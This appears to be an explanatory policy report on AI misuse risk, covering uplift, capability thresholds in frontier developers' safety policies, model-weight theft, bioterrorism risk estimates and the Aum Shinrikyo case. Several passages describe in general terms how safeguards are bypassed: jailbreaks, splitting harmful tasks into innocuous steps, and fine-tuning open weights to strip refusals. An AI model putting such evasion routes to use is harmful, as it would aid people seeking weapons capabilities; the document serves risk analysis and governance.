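# State and non-state misuse of AI: capability thresholds and the case for protecting model weights from theft

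## Who might misuse an AI model, and what the main terms mean

Misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to do harm, for example to make a weapon or to break into computer networks. Since 2023, twelve companies that build large AI models have published policies on how they will handle the most severe risks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of them grade a danger partly by whom the model would help. On Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is a medium risk if it gives some help with a known weapon to a person with a doctorate in the field, a high risk if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with an ordinary science education, and a critical risk, the top level, if it significantly lowers the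 barriers for a low-skilled person.

For known weapons, the risk level on Microsoft's scale rises as the people a model can help become less able. This seems backwards at first, because a government weapons laboratory has trained staff, equipment and money, and could do far more damage than a chemistry graduate working in a garage. But the level doesn't depend only on who receives the help. The amount of help also increases from step to step, and help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon is also rated critical.

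### Uplift and thresholds

The ranking makes more sense if we separate what an actor can already do from what a model adds. The added part is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with a model than with the other means available to them.

Suppose a microbiologist with ten years at the bench and a student who has never kept a culture alive both ask a model why a culture of harmless bacteria keeps dying. They get the same correct answer, a short list of likely causes and the order in which to check them. The microbiologist would have written much the same list herself, so the answer saves her a few minutes. The student was about to give up. In invented figures, her chance of rescuing the culture rises from 95 to 96 per cent and his from 20 to 60. The uplift, or increase in the chance of success, is one percentage point for her and 40 for him, though she is still much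 the better microbiologist. Similarly, a weapons laboratory gains little by asking about a weapon it already knows how to make.

Large uplift does not make an actor formidable, and an actor can also be too unskilled to use the help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast both effects in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), which estimated how much AI would help hackers of different skill levels by 2025. The agency expected novices to gain the most in phishing and other ways of tricking people into giving up access, though from a low base. It expected novices to gain nothing in moving through a network after a break-in, and skilled groups to gain a little. Presumably novices seldom get far enough into a network to use advice on that stage.

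The size of an uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A new model may add a great deal compared with those tools but almost nothing compared with last year's models from other companies. The second comparison measures marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large rise in total risk even when each increase looks acceptable by itself.

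Uplift can in principle be measured by an uplift study, which gives one group a model and another group only, say, the internet, and compares how well they do at the same task. Nobody can run such a study on a real weapon without risking a breach of law or treaty, so researchers substitute harmless tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. How well the results carry over to real weapons is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also note a continuing dispute over whether dangerous AI abilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable people without expertise.

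Developers turn these judgements into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain them. The developer tests a model, usually before release, and if the model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply the protections it has described in advance. The tests seldom give a clear yes or no, so in practice a threshold is mainly a rule for acting under doubt. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first applied its stronger safeguards (known as ASL-3) in May 2025, when it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out.

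### From a lone individual to a leading state

Possible misusers range from lone individuals to the richest governments. For the lower end, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In the safety literature, a novice is someone with this kind of background but no specialist knowledge of weapons. A lone novice has only personal savings to spend and nobody to check the work. A small group can divide the labour and catch some of its own mistakes, but each new member is another person who might reveal the plan.

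Criminal and terrorist organisations have income, members who can work full time, and some experience of hiding what they do. The strongest are about as capable as some governments. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC placed organised cyber crime groups in the same tier as capable states and the companies that sell hacking services to states. It ranked only the most capable states higher, and it ranked less-skilled criminals, activists and hackers for hire lower.

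The next type of actor is the well-resourced team, which Anthropic describes as having roughly millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. The team lacks a world-leading specialist, one of only a few hundred, whom it would have to recruit to develop a new weapon without an AI model's help. This description could fit a modest state programme or a private one.

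States of moderate means have expert teams and can order institutions to cooperate, and leading states can do the same on a larger scale. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on such operations. A poor country can evidently be strong in one field, so a state's capability has to be judged separately for hacking, biology and other fields. There are also no natural breaks between levels of capability. RAND sorts attackers into its own five classes but treats them as points on a continuum.

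### What "state" and "non-state" stand for

The legal distinction between state and non-state actors is fairly clear. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 deals with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* quotes its definition of a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers terrorists, but also a trading company or a scientist acting on his own account.

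For judging danger, "state" and "non-state" are shorthand for several traits that usually go together. A state has more money and more skilled people, and it can keep a team on one target for years with no return. RAND notes that most intrusions of the most advanced kind go undiscovered for years. A state also protects its employees from arrest at home, whereas criminals and terrorists usually have to hide from the police while they work.

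Unlike the other factors, exposure to retaliation gives states a reason for restraint. Other governments can retaliate against a state's territory, trade and armed forces. A lone attacker has little for them to target and may not expect to survive the attack.

An actor can have some of these properties without the others. A criminal gang whose government tolerates it has protection from arrest but no state budget. A proxy, meaning a group that acts for a government without belonging to it, may have state money, while the government avoids some retaliation by denying any connection. The law firm Lewis Silkin, summarising the NCSC's annual review for 2023, reports that the agency had begun to count "state-aligned actors" as a new threat to Britain's critical infrastructure, alongside states. Their activity was often crude, such as defacing websites or flooding them with traffic, but some had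 said they wanted to do more destructive things.

Official language sometimes leaves unclear how a criminal group is related to a state. The NCSC (2024) counted British, US and Australian sanctions on members of Evil Corp, a Russian crime gang, among measures against hackers "emanating from hostile states". That wording identifies where the gang is based but not whether the state directs it.

Actors in one category also help those in another. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to refrain from supporting non-state actors who try to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which suggests the Council thought such support was possible. Such transfers are common in computer crime. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models and sell the resulting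 tools as a service to novices. A novice with a good supplier can do more than a novice alone, and a threshold based only on what one person can do alone with one model will miss this.

### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

What an actor can do with a model depends on how they access it. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and it costs far more than using the finished model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished model. These models are old now, but the difference in cost explains why a copy of the weights is worth having. Someone with a copy avoids the cost of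 training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which RAND thinks one might infer from the weights themselves.

Most people who use the leading models have no access to the weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on machines the developer controls, and send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can inspect it, refuse it, close the account or fix a fault for all users at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. People can run their copies wherever they like, and the developer sees none of the requests. Publication is also irreversible, because taking the file down from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

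Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. Some are built into the model's weights during training. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less of it, and they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards operate around the model. Separate programs check inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, staff and software monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and the developer can vet users with a legitimate need for sensitive answers before exempting them from the filters. Users still get around safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to avoid being blocked or refused, or by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. However, the developer can improve the safeguards around the model after release and has a chance to notice an attack in progress.

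A downloaded copy comes without the surrounding layer. It keeps the refusals trained into the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that a user who holds the weights can remove these much more easily, for instance by training the model a little further on harmful examples. A determined misuser might well have both the skill and the wish to do that, though many users would not.

### The misuser and the thief

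The misuser, who wants the model's help to do harm, can therefore be a different person from the thief, who wants the weights. Anthropic separates the two in its policy, which calls for a developer to argue that neither its products nor theft of its weights will make dangerous actors much more likely to cause catastrophe. As Anthropic described its defences in 2025, deployment measures make it hard to get dangerous help from the hosted model, and security controls protect the weights from theft. Neither defence can replace the other, because someone who copies the weights can bypass even a perfect content filter, and a paying customer can jailbreak the hosted model without stealing anything.

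The two roles call for different skills. A misuser who wants a biological weapon needs laboratory space, materials and enough understanding to follow the model's advice, plus some persistence with the filters if the model is hosted. They don't need to break into a company's network. The NCSC expected most hacking groups other than the most capable states to use or adapt models that are already on sale or open to download. A thief needs no knowledge of biology but has to get inside a well-defended company and move out, unnoticed, a file that may run to terabytes. An insider, such as an employee or contractor with legitimate access, may not need to know much about hacking either. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

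Motives also differ, and a thief may have no interest in weapons. They may want to save the cost of training a rival model, sell the weights, or embarrass the company. In 2023 a language model belonging to Meta, the owner of Facebook, leaked online. Whoever released it did not need to have a use for it, since everyone who downloaded the file could find their own. A leak like this is different from a break-in, and as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft.

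For known weapons, developers worry most about misuse by novices, but novices are among the least plausible thieves of a well-guarded model. Leading states are the most plausible, and they need the least help with such weapons. A novice can run a stolen model only after someone more capable has stolen it and then sold it, published it or failed to secure it.

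## Why help to poorly resourced actors is treated as the critical danger

The case for worrying most about novices and small groups has five premises. Far more individuals than governments could try to misuse a model. A few of them want to kill huge numbers of people. Lack of skill has been the main thing stopping them. Threats of retaliation deter them less than states. Finally, a model can coach all of them at once, while a human expert could coach only a handful and might report them to the police.

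All five are open to dispute, and some carry more of the conclusion than others. A short formula shows how they fit together.

### A formula for added harm

For any one class of actor, such as novices or state weapons programmes, the harm that a model adds is

n × a × (p with AI − p without AI) × h

where n is the number of actors in the class, a is the chance that each one attempts an attack or uses a weapon it has, p is the chance of success, and h is the harm from one success. The sum over all classes is the total added harm. The bracket is the uplift. An actor who would succeed anyway has a small bracket, and an actor who would never use the weapon has an a of zero, so neither adds much harm however good the model is.

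The table works through three cases with invented numbers. The unit of harm is one successful attack with a known weapon.

| Invented case | Actors (n) | Chance of attempt, use or accident (a) | Chance of success without and with AI (p) | Harm per success (h) | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, known weapon | 200 | 100% | 0.1% → 1% | 1 | 1.8 |
| State programmes, known weapon | 10 | 0.5% | 80% → 90% | 1 | 0.005 |
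| State programmes, novel weapon | 10 | 5% | 5% → 50% | 100 | 22.5 |

With the known weapon, the model raises a state programme's chance of success by ten percentage points and a novice's by less than one. Yet novices account for 360 times as much added harm, because there are more of them and they all intend to attack.

If only one person tried instead of 200, the novices' figure would fall to 0.009, less than twice the states' figure. So the ranking depends on a fair number of attempts, or on a much larger uplift for each one.

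With a novel weapon the order reverses, and the states' 22.5 far exceeds the novices' 1.8. The weapon does 100 times the harm, the chance of release is ten times higher, and the uplift is 4.5 times larger because the states could not already make it. The chance of release includes accidents, such as the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, as well as deliberate use.

The usual ranking therefore applies to known weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats novel weapons, which might do far more damage than COVID-19, as a separate danger. For these weapons, the company is concerned about moderately resourced actors, including teams with expert backing.

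Even for known weapons, the ranking assumes that a small group can do as much harm as a large one. With most weapons, the damage grows with the attacker's money and staff, but a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it. This is largely why developers worry about biology first. Anthropic expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. It thinks knowledge would do less to speed up the development of nuclear and radiological weapons, because access to materials is the tighter limit.

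### How many people would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate these quantities for just the danger of one person, or a group of up to five, starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. About 20 million more have the money and a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million have the money but no such degree.

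Hardly any of them would try to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.03 in every million science graduates would put at least a month's work into it in a given year, or 0.6 attempts a year across 20 million people. He assumes a rate ten times higher for the specialists, who are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. So the argument's first premise is true of the people a model could make dangerous, but very few of them want to make such a weapon.

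The evidence for these rates is thin. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, but public records miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For ricin, a plant poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions. His range for science graduates runs from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it.

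Almost nobody today combines the wish to cause mass death with the competence to do it. This is a common objection to treating help for poorly resourced actors as the critical danger, but the argument for doing so depends on it. If the wish and the competence are rare and mostly separate, a tool that supplies competence matters most to people who have only the wish. The objection is stronger if the traits that draw someone to mass violence also make them careless or impatient. Righetti cites one study in which 26 per cent of lone attackers had revealed specific plans beforehand, and a chatbot can't stop its user from doing that. He also expects most people to give up quickly. Of those who put in a month's work, he thinks about a third would last three months and 8 per cent a year. A model that helped only the most patient would add little, because they are few and already have the best chance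 of succeeding.

Others doubt that attackers would choose biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter is a lone man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would use a bioweapon instead of bullets. Past behaviour suggests he wouldn't. According to the research Righetti reviewed, lone attackers usually pick simple plots, and many terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible. A contagious disease may also kill the attacker's own side. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

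However, attackers may prefer simple weapons partly because other weapons are difficult, and that preference would weaken as the difficulty fell. Al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity, but they later carried it out. A lone attacker also has fewer allies to avoid harming. The objections are still good reasons to give a a very low value, but Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, and when h is that large, even a very low a can matter.

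### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented test of the premise about skill is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from key insiders, some of them in prison or on death row. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive by any non-state group discovered so far.

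The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to bring it about. The cult also had resources and expertise that no lone novice could match. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level.

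Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released what it believed to be botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. No one is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult then released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured many more.

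On one reading, the biological work failed for lack of skill. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report posted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's lead biologist knew viruses, not bacteria, while its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. An expert adviser on call at all hours might have caught several of these mistakes. If so, a good AI model would have raised the cult's chance of success considerably.

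The other reading is that the cult failed because of the way it worked. Bleek gives its bungling about as much weight as the inherent difficulty of the task. When members tested the supposed toxin on mice, the mice were unaffected, but the cult sprayed it from trucks anyway. According to CNAS, senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, a chapter on the cult's engineering, attributes its troubles in those fields to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A chatbot can tell people that a test has failed, but the cult already had that information and ignored it. A chatbot also can't make a leader patient or give his staff months of laboratory practice.

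The cult's success with sarin counts against a purely organisational explanation, since the same leaders with the same bad habits produced a working nerve agent. Differences in skill seem to explain much of the gap between the cult's chemistry and its biology. The two explanations overlap, though, because impatience and false reporting may do more harm in biological work, which needs repeated trials and honest records of what went wrong.

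We cannot tell from one strange group in the 1990s how much a model would help a novice today. But Aum's money and few scientists were not enough, and a lone novice would have even more to make up. Righetti found only one other study with explicit estimates, published by Rose and colleagues in 2024. Its 12 experts gave novices at most a 5 per cent chance of making a known virus that could cause a pandemic, and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 per cent. They gave groups with better facilities and up to tens of specialists only 40 to 50 per cent. This suggests that the experts, too, did not expect more staff and money to guarantee success.

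### Deterrence and attribution

The threat of punishment deters attackers only if they expect to be identified (a process called attribution) and have something to lose. A state has far more to lose than a lone attacker, and someone who welcomes the end of the world may feel they have nothing to lose.

Aum welcomed the end of the world, but fear of the police still interrupted its weapons work. Bleek writes that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because investigators could have traced orders to it. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, though the police did not know they existed. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992. CNAS describes the police effort as remarkably lax overall, yet reports that occasional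 police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

The premise about deterrence is therefore only partly true. Fear of retaliation did not stop Aum from attacking, though fear of being discovered beforehand delayed it by years. Escaping consequences for its early crimes, including murders, also emboldened the cult. A lone attacker is probably harder to discover than a cult with two dozen properties, because there are fewer people who could reveal the plan and less to notice.

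States are not always restrained. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, and its victims had no comparable weapons to retaliate with. A government might also hope that a deliberate outbreak would be mistaken for a natural one. The 0.5 per cent chance of use in the invented example is therefore a guess about how states will behave, and the chance would rise if they believed they could avoid attribution or retaliation.

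### Whether a model can teach practical skill

If an actor has the intent and avoids discovery, the argument depends on the bracketed part of the formula. The main dispute is over tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

Those who think tacit knowledge is a strong barrier point to experience in their own laboratories. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out such procedures, even under supervision. Published methods leave out details, and an experiment that works in one laboratory often fails in the next until someone finds out why. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, much, if not all, of the sensitive information that chatbots offer is already online, and people have rarely turned theory into a working bioweapon. If lack of information was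 never the obstacle, more information should change little. The article also cites a British assessment from July 2023, now far out of date, that AI was equivalent to an extremely junior analyst.

The opposing side replies that many claims about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, including Aum, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. Some students also learn fast. In one test, AI systems already did well on questions that virologists had written and thought only people with hands-on experience could answer. Righetti infers that this knowledge was not so obscure to begin with.

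Much of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. Some tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand, which comes only with practice. Some consists of details that nobody has bothered to publish, which a model may know or work out. Some is judgement about why an experiment failed. Here a model has an advantage over a textbook, because the user can describe the result or show a photograph and ask what to change. That doesn't replace practice, but it may shorten it, and controlled trials with harmless tasks have begun to measure by how much.

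Anthropic says it does not know how much its models would help a real attacker, partly because the experts disagree about tacit knowledge, but it expects that a non-expert would need steady guidance over weeks or months, with dozens of questions. If that is right, the developer has a chance to block the guidance at each exchange. A model could then help many people at once only if its safeguards failed repeatedly for each of them, or if they all shared one reliable jailbreak.

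The baseline is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at a January 2026 meeting thought tacit knowledge and patchy, variable biological data made uplift harder to measure.

### From test results to expected deaths

Developers test models in the laboratory and on paper, but a test score doesn't say how many people might die. Righetti's report is an attempt to convert one into the other. He multiplies six quantities, which are a more detailed version of the formula:

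- the number of people with a given education and enough money (n);
- the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who could also manage it in the real world without being stopped, and the chance that a release starts an epidemic (together, p);
- the share who would try in a given year (a);
- the average number of deaths in such an epidemic (h).

He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. He estimated each quantity from historical comparisons and interviews, and for several he also used a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. He then ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each quantity from its range of plausible values.

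He estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles. He puts the chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15 per cent a year, which gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average, since nearly every year would have no deaths and a very rare year could have millions.

Next, Righetti supposes that a future model passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He then raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from about 1 to 11 per cent and makes smaller changes for the other groups. He also doubles the share of non-specialists who would try, reasoning that better odds would attract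 more people.

| | Before | If a model passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are those within which Righetti is 90 per cent confident that the true value lies.

Multiplying out his central estimates gives totals close to the simulated ones and shows where the risk comes from. Specialists account for about 70 per cent of the risk before the model becomes available, but people without a doctorate in laboratory biology account for nearly 90 per cent of the increase. The people most dangerous today are therefore largely not the ones a model would make more dangerous, as expected from the argument about uplift.

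A weakness of this calculation is that nearly half of the increase comes from assuming that twice as many non-specialists would try, which no laboratory trial can test. Righetti's own checks also suggest that the result depends heavily on how many people try. If he raises only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If he also raises the share who would try, to one in a million, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

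Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Across both groups, the median estimate was a rise in the yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and in expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone expected a smaller rise in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement with him on average is weaker support than if they had worked independently.

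Righetti puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that such a model would need targeted safeguards, though he warns against overreaction. Anthropic cites his report as preliminary evidence that AI could materially raise the likelihood of such attacks, but says that great uncertainty remains.

He argues that help to novices could be dangerous enough on its own to justify safeguards, if his estimates of intent are roughly right. His figures cannot show that novices are a greater danger than states, because he makes no estimate for states or large groups. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for a model to make a difference.

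## How AI companies write the distinction into their thresholds

Righetti's calculation assumes a model that lets an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus within three months. AI companies write thresholds about similar graduates but leave out the number. They describe whom a model must help, what it must help them do, and sometimes what baseline that help is compared with, and then list the protections they will apply.

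Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still using it to assess its models in September 2026, although Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The table compares the two companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons with those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025).

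| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | To do what | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No date given | Make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use it | Filters, vetting of exempt users, jailbreak testing and security controls (ASL-3) |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on early detection |
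| OpenAI, High | A novice with basic relevant training | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | No separate date given | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production of a regulated or new one | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
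| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | The harm expected without the model | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A safety case, which company leaders must approve before release |
| Meta, low and moderate skill | Low- and moderate-skilled actors | What they could do without the model | Obtain known weapons of medium impact | No release while the uplift is significant; a halt if the model uniquely enables an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
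| Meta, high skill | High-skilled actors | What they could do without the model | Obtain high-impact biological weapons, whether equivalent to known ones or new | The same |

None of these rows contains the word "state", though Anthropic used it for a time before replacing it with other wording.

### Anthropic: from state programmes to scarce specialists

Until March 2025, Anthropic had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which concerned people with basic technical training. Version 2.1 of its policy then added a higher one for a model that could substantially increase what "moderately resourced state programs" can develop.

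This wording separated the two thresholds by the kind of actor, which is slightly odd. A private programme with the same money and scientists would gain just as much from the model as a government one, yet the wording mentioned only the government one. The label also gave little information about the weapon. A modest state programme might want help with an old nerve agent or with a pathogen nobody has made before, and the invented figures in the previous section suggest that these are very different dangers.

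Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, instead separated known from novel weapons and limited both thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. Three months later, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 keeps that revision.

Anthropic's threshold is now based on the view that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to developing a new weapon of this kind. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that expertise, so that a well-resourced team could get from designing the agent to spreading it. The stages in between, such as testing the design and preparing the agent for use, also count where relevant.

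Footnotes contain most of the detail that makes this testable. Some give the figures already cited for the team's budget and training and for the few hundred specialists. Anthropic chose this team size to reflect what real attackers could plausibly assemble. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline for comparison is a world in which the team has only the best AI models of 2023.

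A hypothetical team of eight recent graduates with $5 million could have run a good laboratory in 2023 and used that year's chatbots to summarise papers, but they would still have had to find one of those few hundred specialists and persuade him to join. Most would have refused, and some would have called the police. A later model crosses the threshold if it lets the team manage without the specialist, but not if it only makes them twice as fast at work they could already do.

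The budget in the footnote can be fairly small because money alone doesn't solve the team's problem. A state could offer a specialist more money or order him to take part, so the model should matter most to teams that can do neither. In its threshold, Anthropic has in effect replaced a state programme with a team that a state, a company or a rich sect could put together.

The change also lowered the amount of damage the threshold requires. In the risk report discussed in the previous section, Anthropic was concerned about novel weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. However, the model now has to replace a specialist, not just give a good deal of help to an expert-backed team. It is hard to tell whether the threshold has become easier or harder to cross overall.

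### What the baseline year does

Anthropic and OpenAI both compare their models with a fixed past baseline, which is 2023 for Anthropic and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for OpenAI. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. A company that compared each model only with the one before would find a rise of two points every time and might approve all five, even though the fifth model would raise the chance by ten points over the 2021 baseline.

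The drawback is that strict safeguards may achieve little if a rival's model already gives a novice the same ten points. Anthropic deals with this outside the threshold, in its risk reports, which must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where the company adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If that small addition is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve other reports themselves.

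OpenAI applies the comparison when it chooses which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, at that cost or *by that threat actor* with the tools of about 2021. The last condition reflects the argument about uplift, because an attack that a state laboratory could carry out in 2021 still counts as new if a novice can now do it.

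### OpenAI: skill, novelty and automation

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in how new the danger is and, in biology, in who the user is. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. For biological threats, a model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat, which OpenAI links to a risk of more frequent attacks by "non-state actors". It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the pathogens that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top category.

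So a model that greatly helps a novice is High, while a model that helps an expert may be Critical or may meet neither threshold, depending on the weapon. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The top two of its three tiers repeat the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, explicitly includes a model that gives experts minor uplift or lowers barriers for them.

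The Critical threshold also has an alternative condition that doesn't involve a user. A model qualifies if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the full production of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention. A known pathogen is enough for this condition. The distinction between novice and expert no longer matters because the model carries out every step itself.

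The legal framework sets a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, though the threshold wording is almost the same. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

The consequences of a Critical finding are also less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI's written rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level of hacking capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the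 rest under monitoring. The Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. In practice, OpenAI took "halt" to mean stopping some of the work while it put new controls in place, which is a defensible reading of the rule but not the one most readers would expect.

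### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one level for helping a non-expert with a known biological threat and another for helping an expert with a novel one, much like the division Anthropic adopted nearly two years later. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced them with a single level for helping a "low-resourced" actor, and in September 2025 it widened that level to include actors with medium resources. The current wording covers the lone graduate and probably Anthropic's well-resourced team, but not a leading state, which has high resources.

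Resources and skill don't always go together, though. A retired virologist with a small pension has plenty of skill but few resources, while a wealthy heir with no scientific education has the reverse. The virologist clearly falls within Google DeepMind's level. She would not count as a novice under OpenAI's High threshold, and she has more than the basic background described in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

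Meta classifies actors by skill, regardless of legal status. A government laboratory and a private group of equally able scientists are both high-skilled actors, and a poorly trained militia is in the lower class whether or not a government pays it. Unlike the two-level schemes of Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta's thresholds also cover a model that helps highly skilled people obtain a high-impact biological weapon equivalent to a known one. Microsoft's scale, described at the start, also includes help to experts with known weapons, but only as a medium risk.

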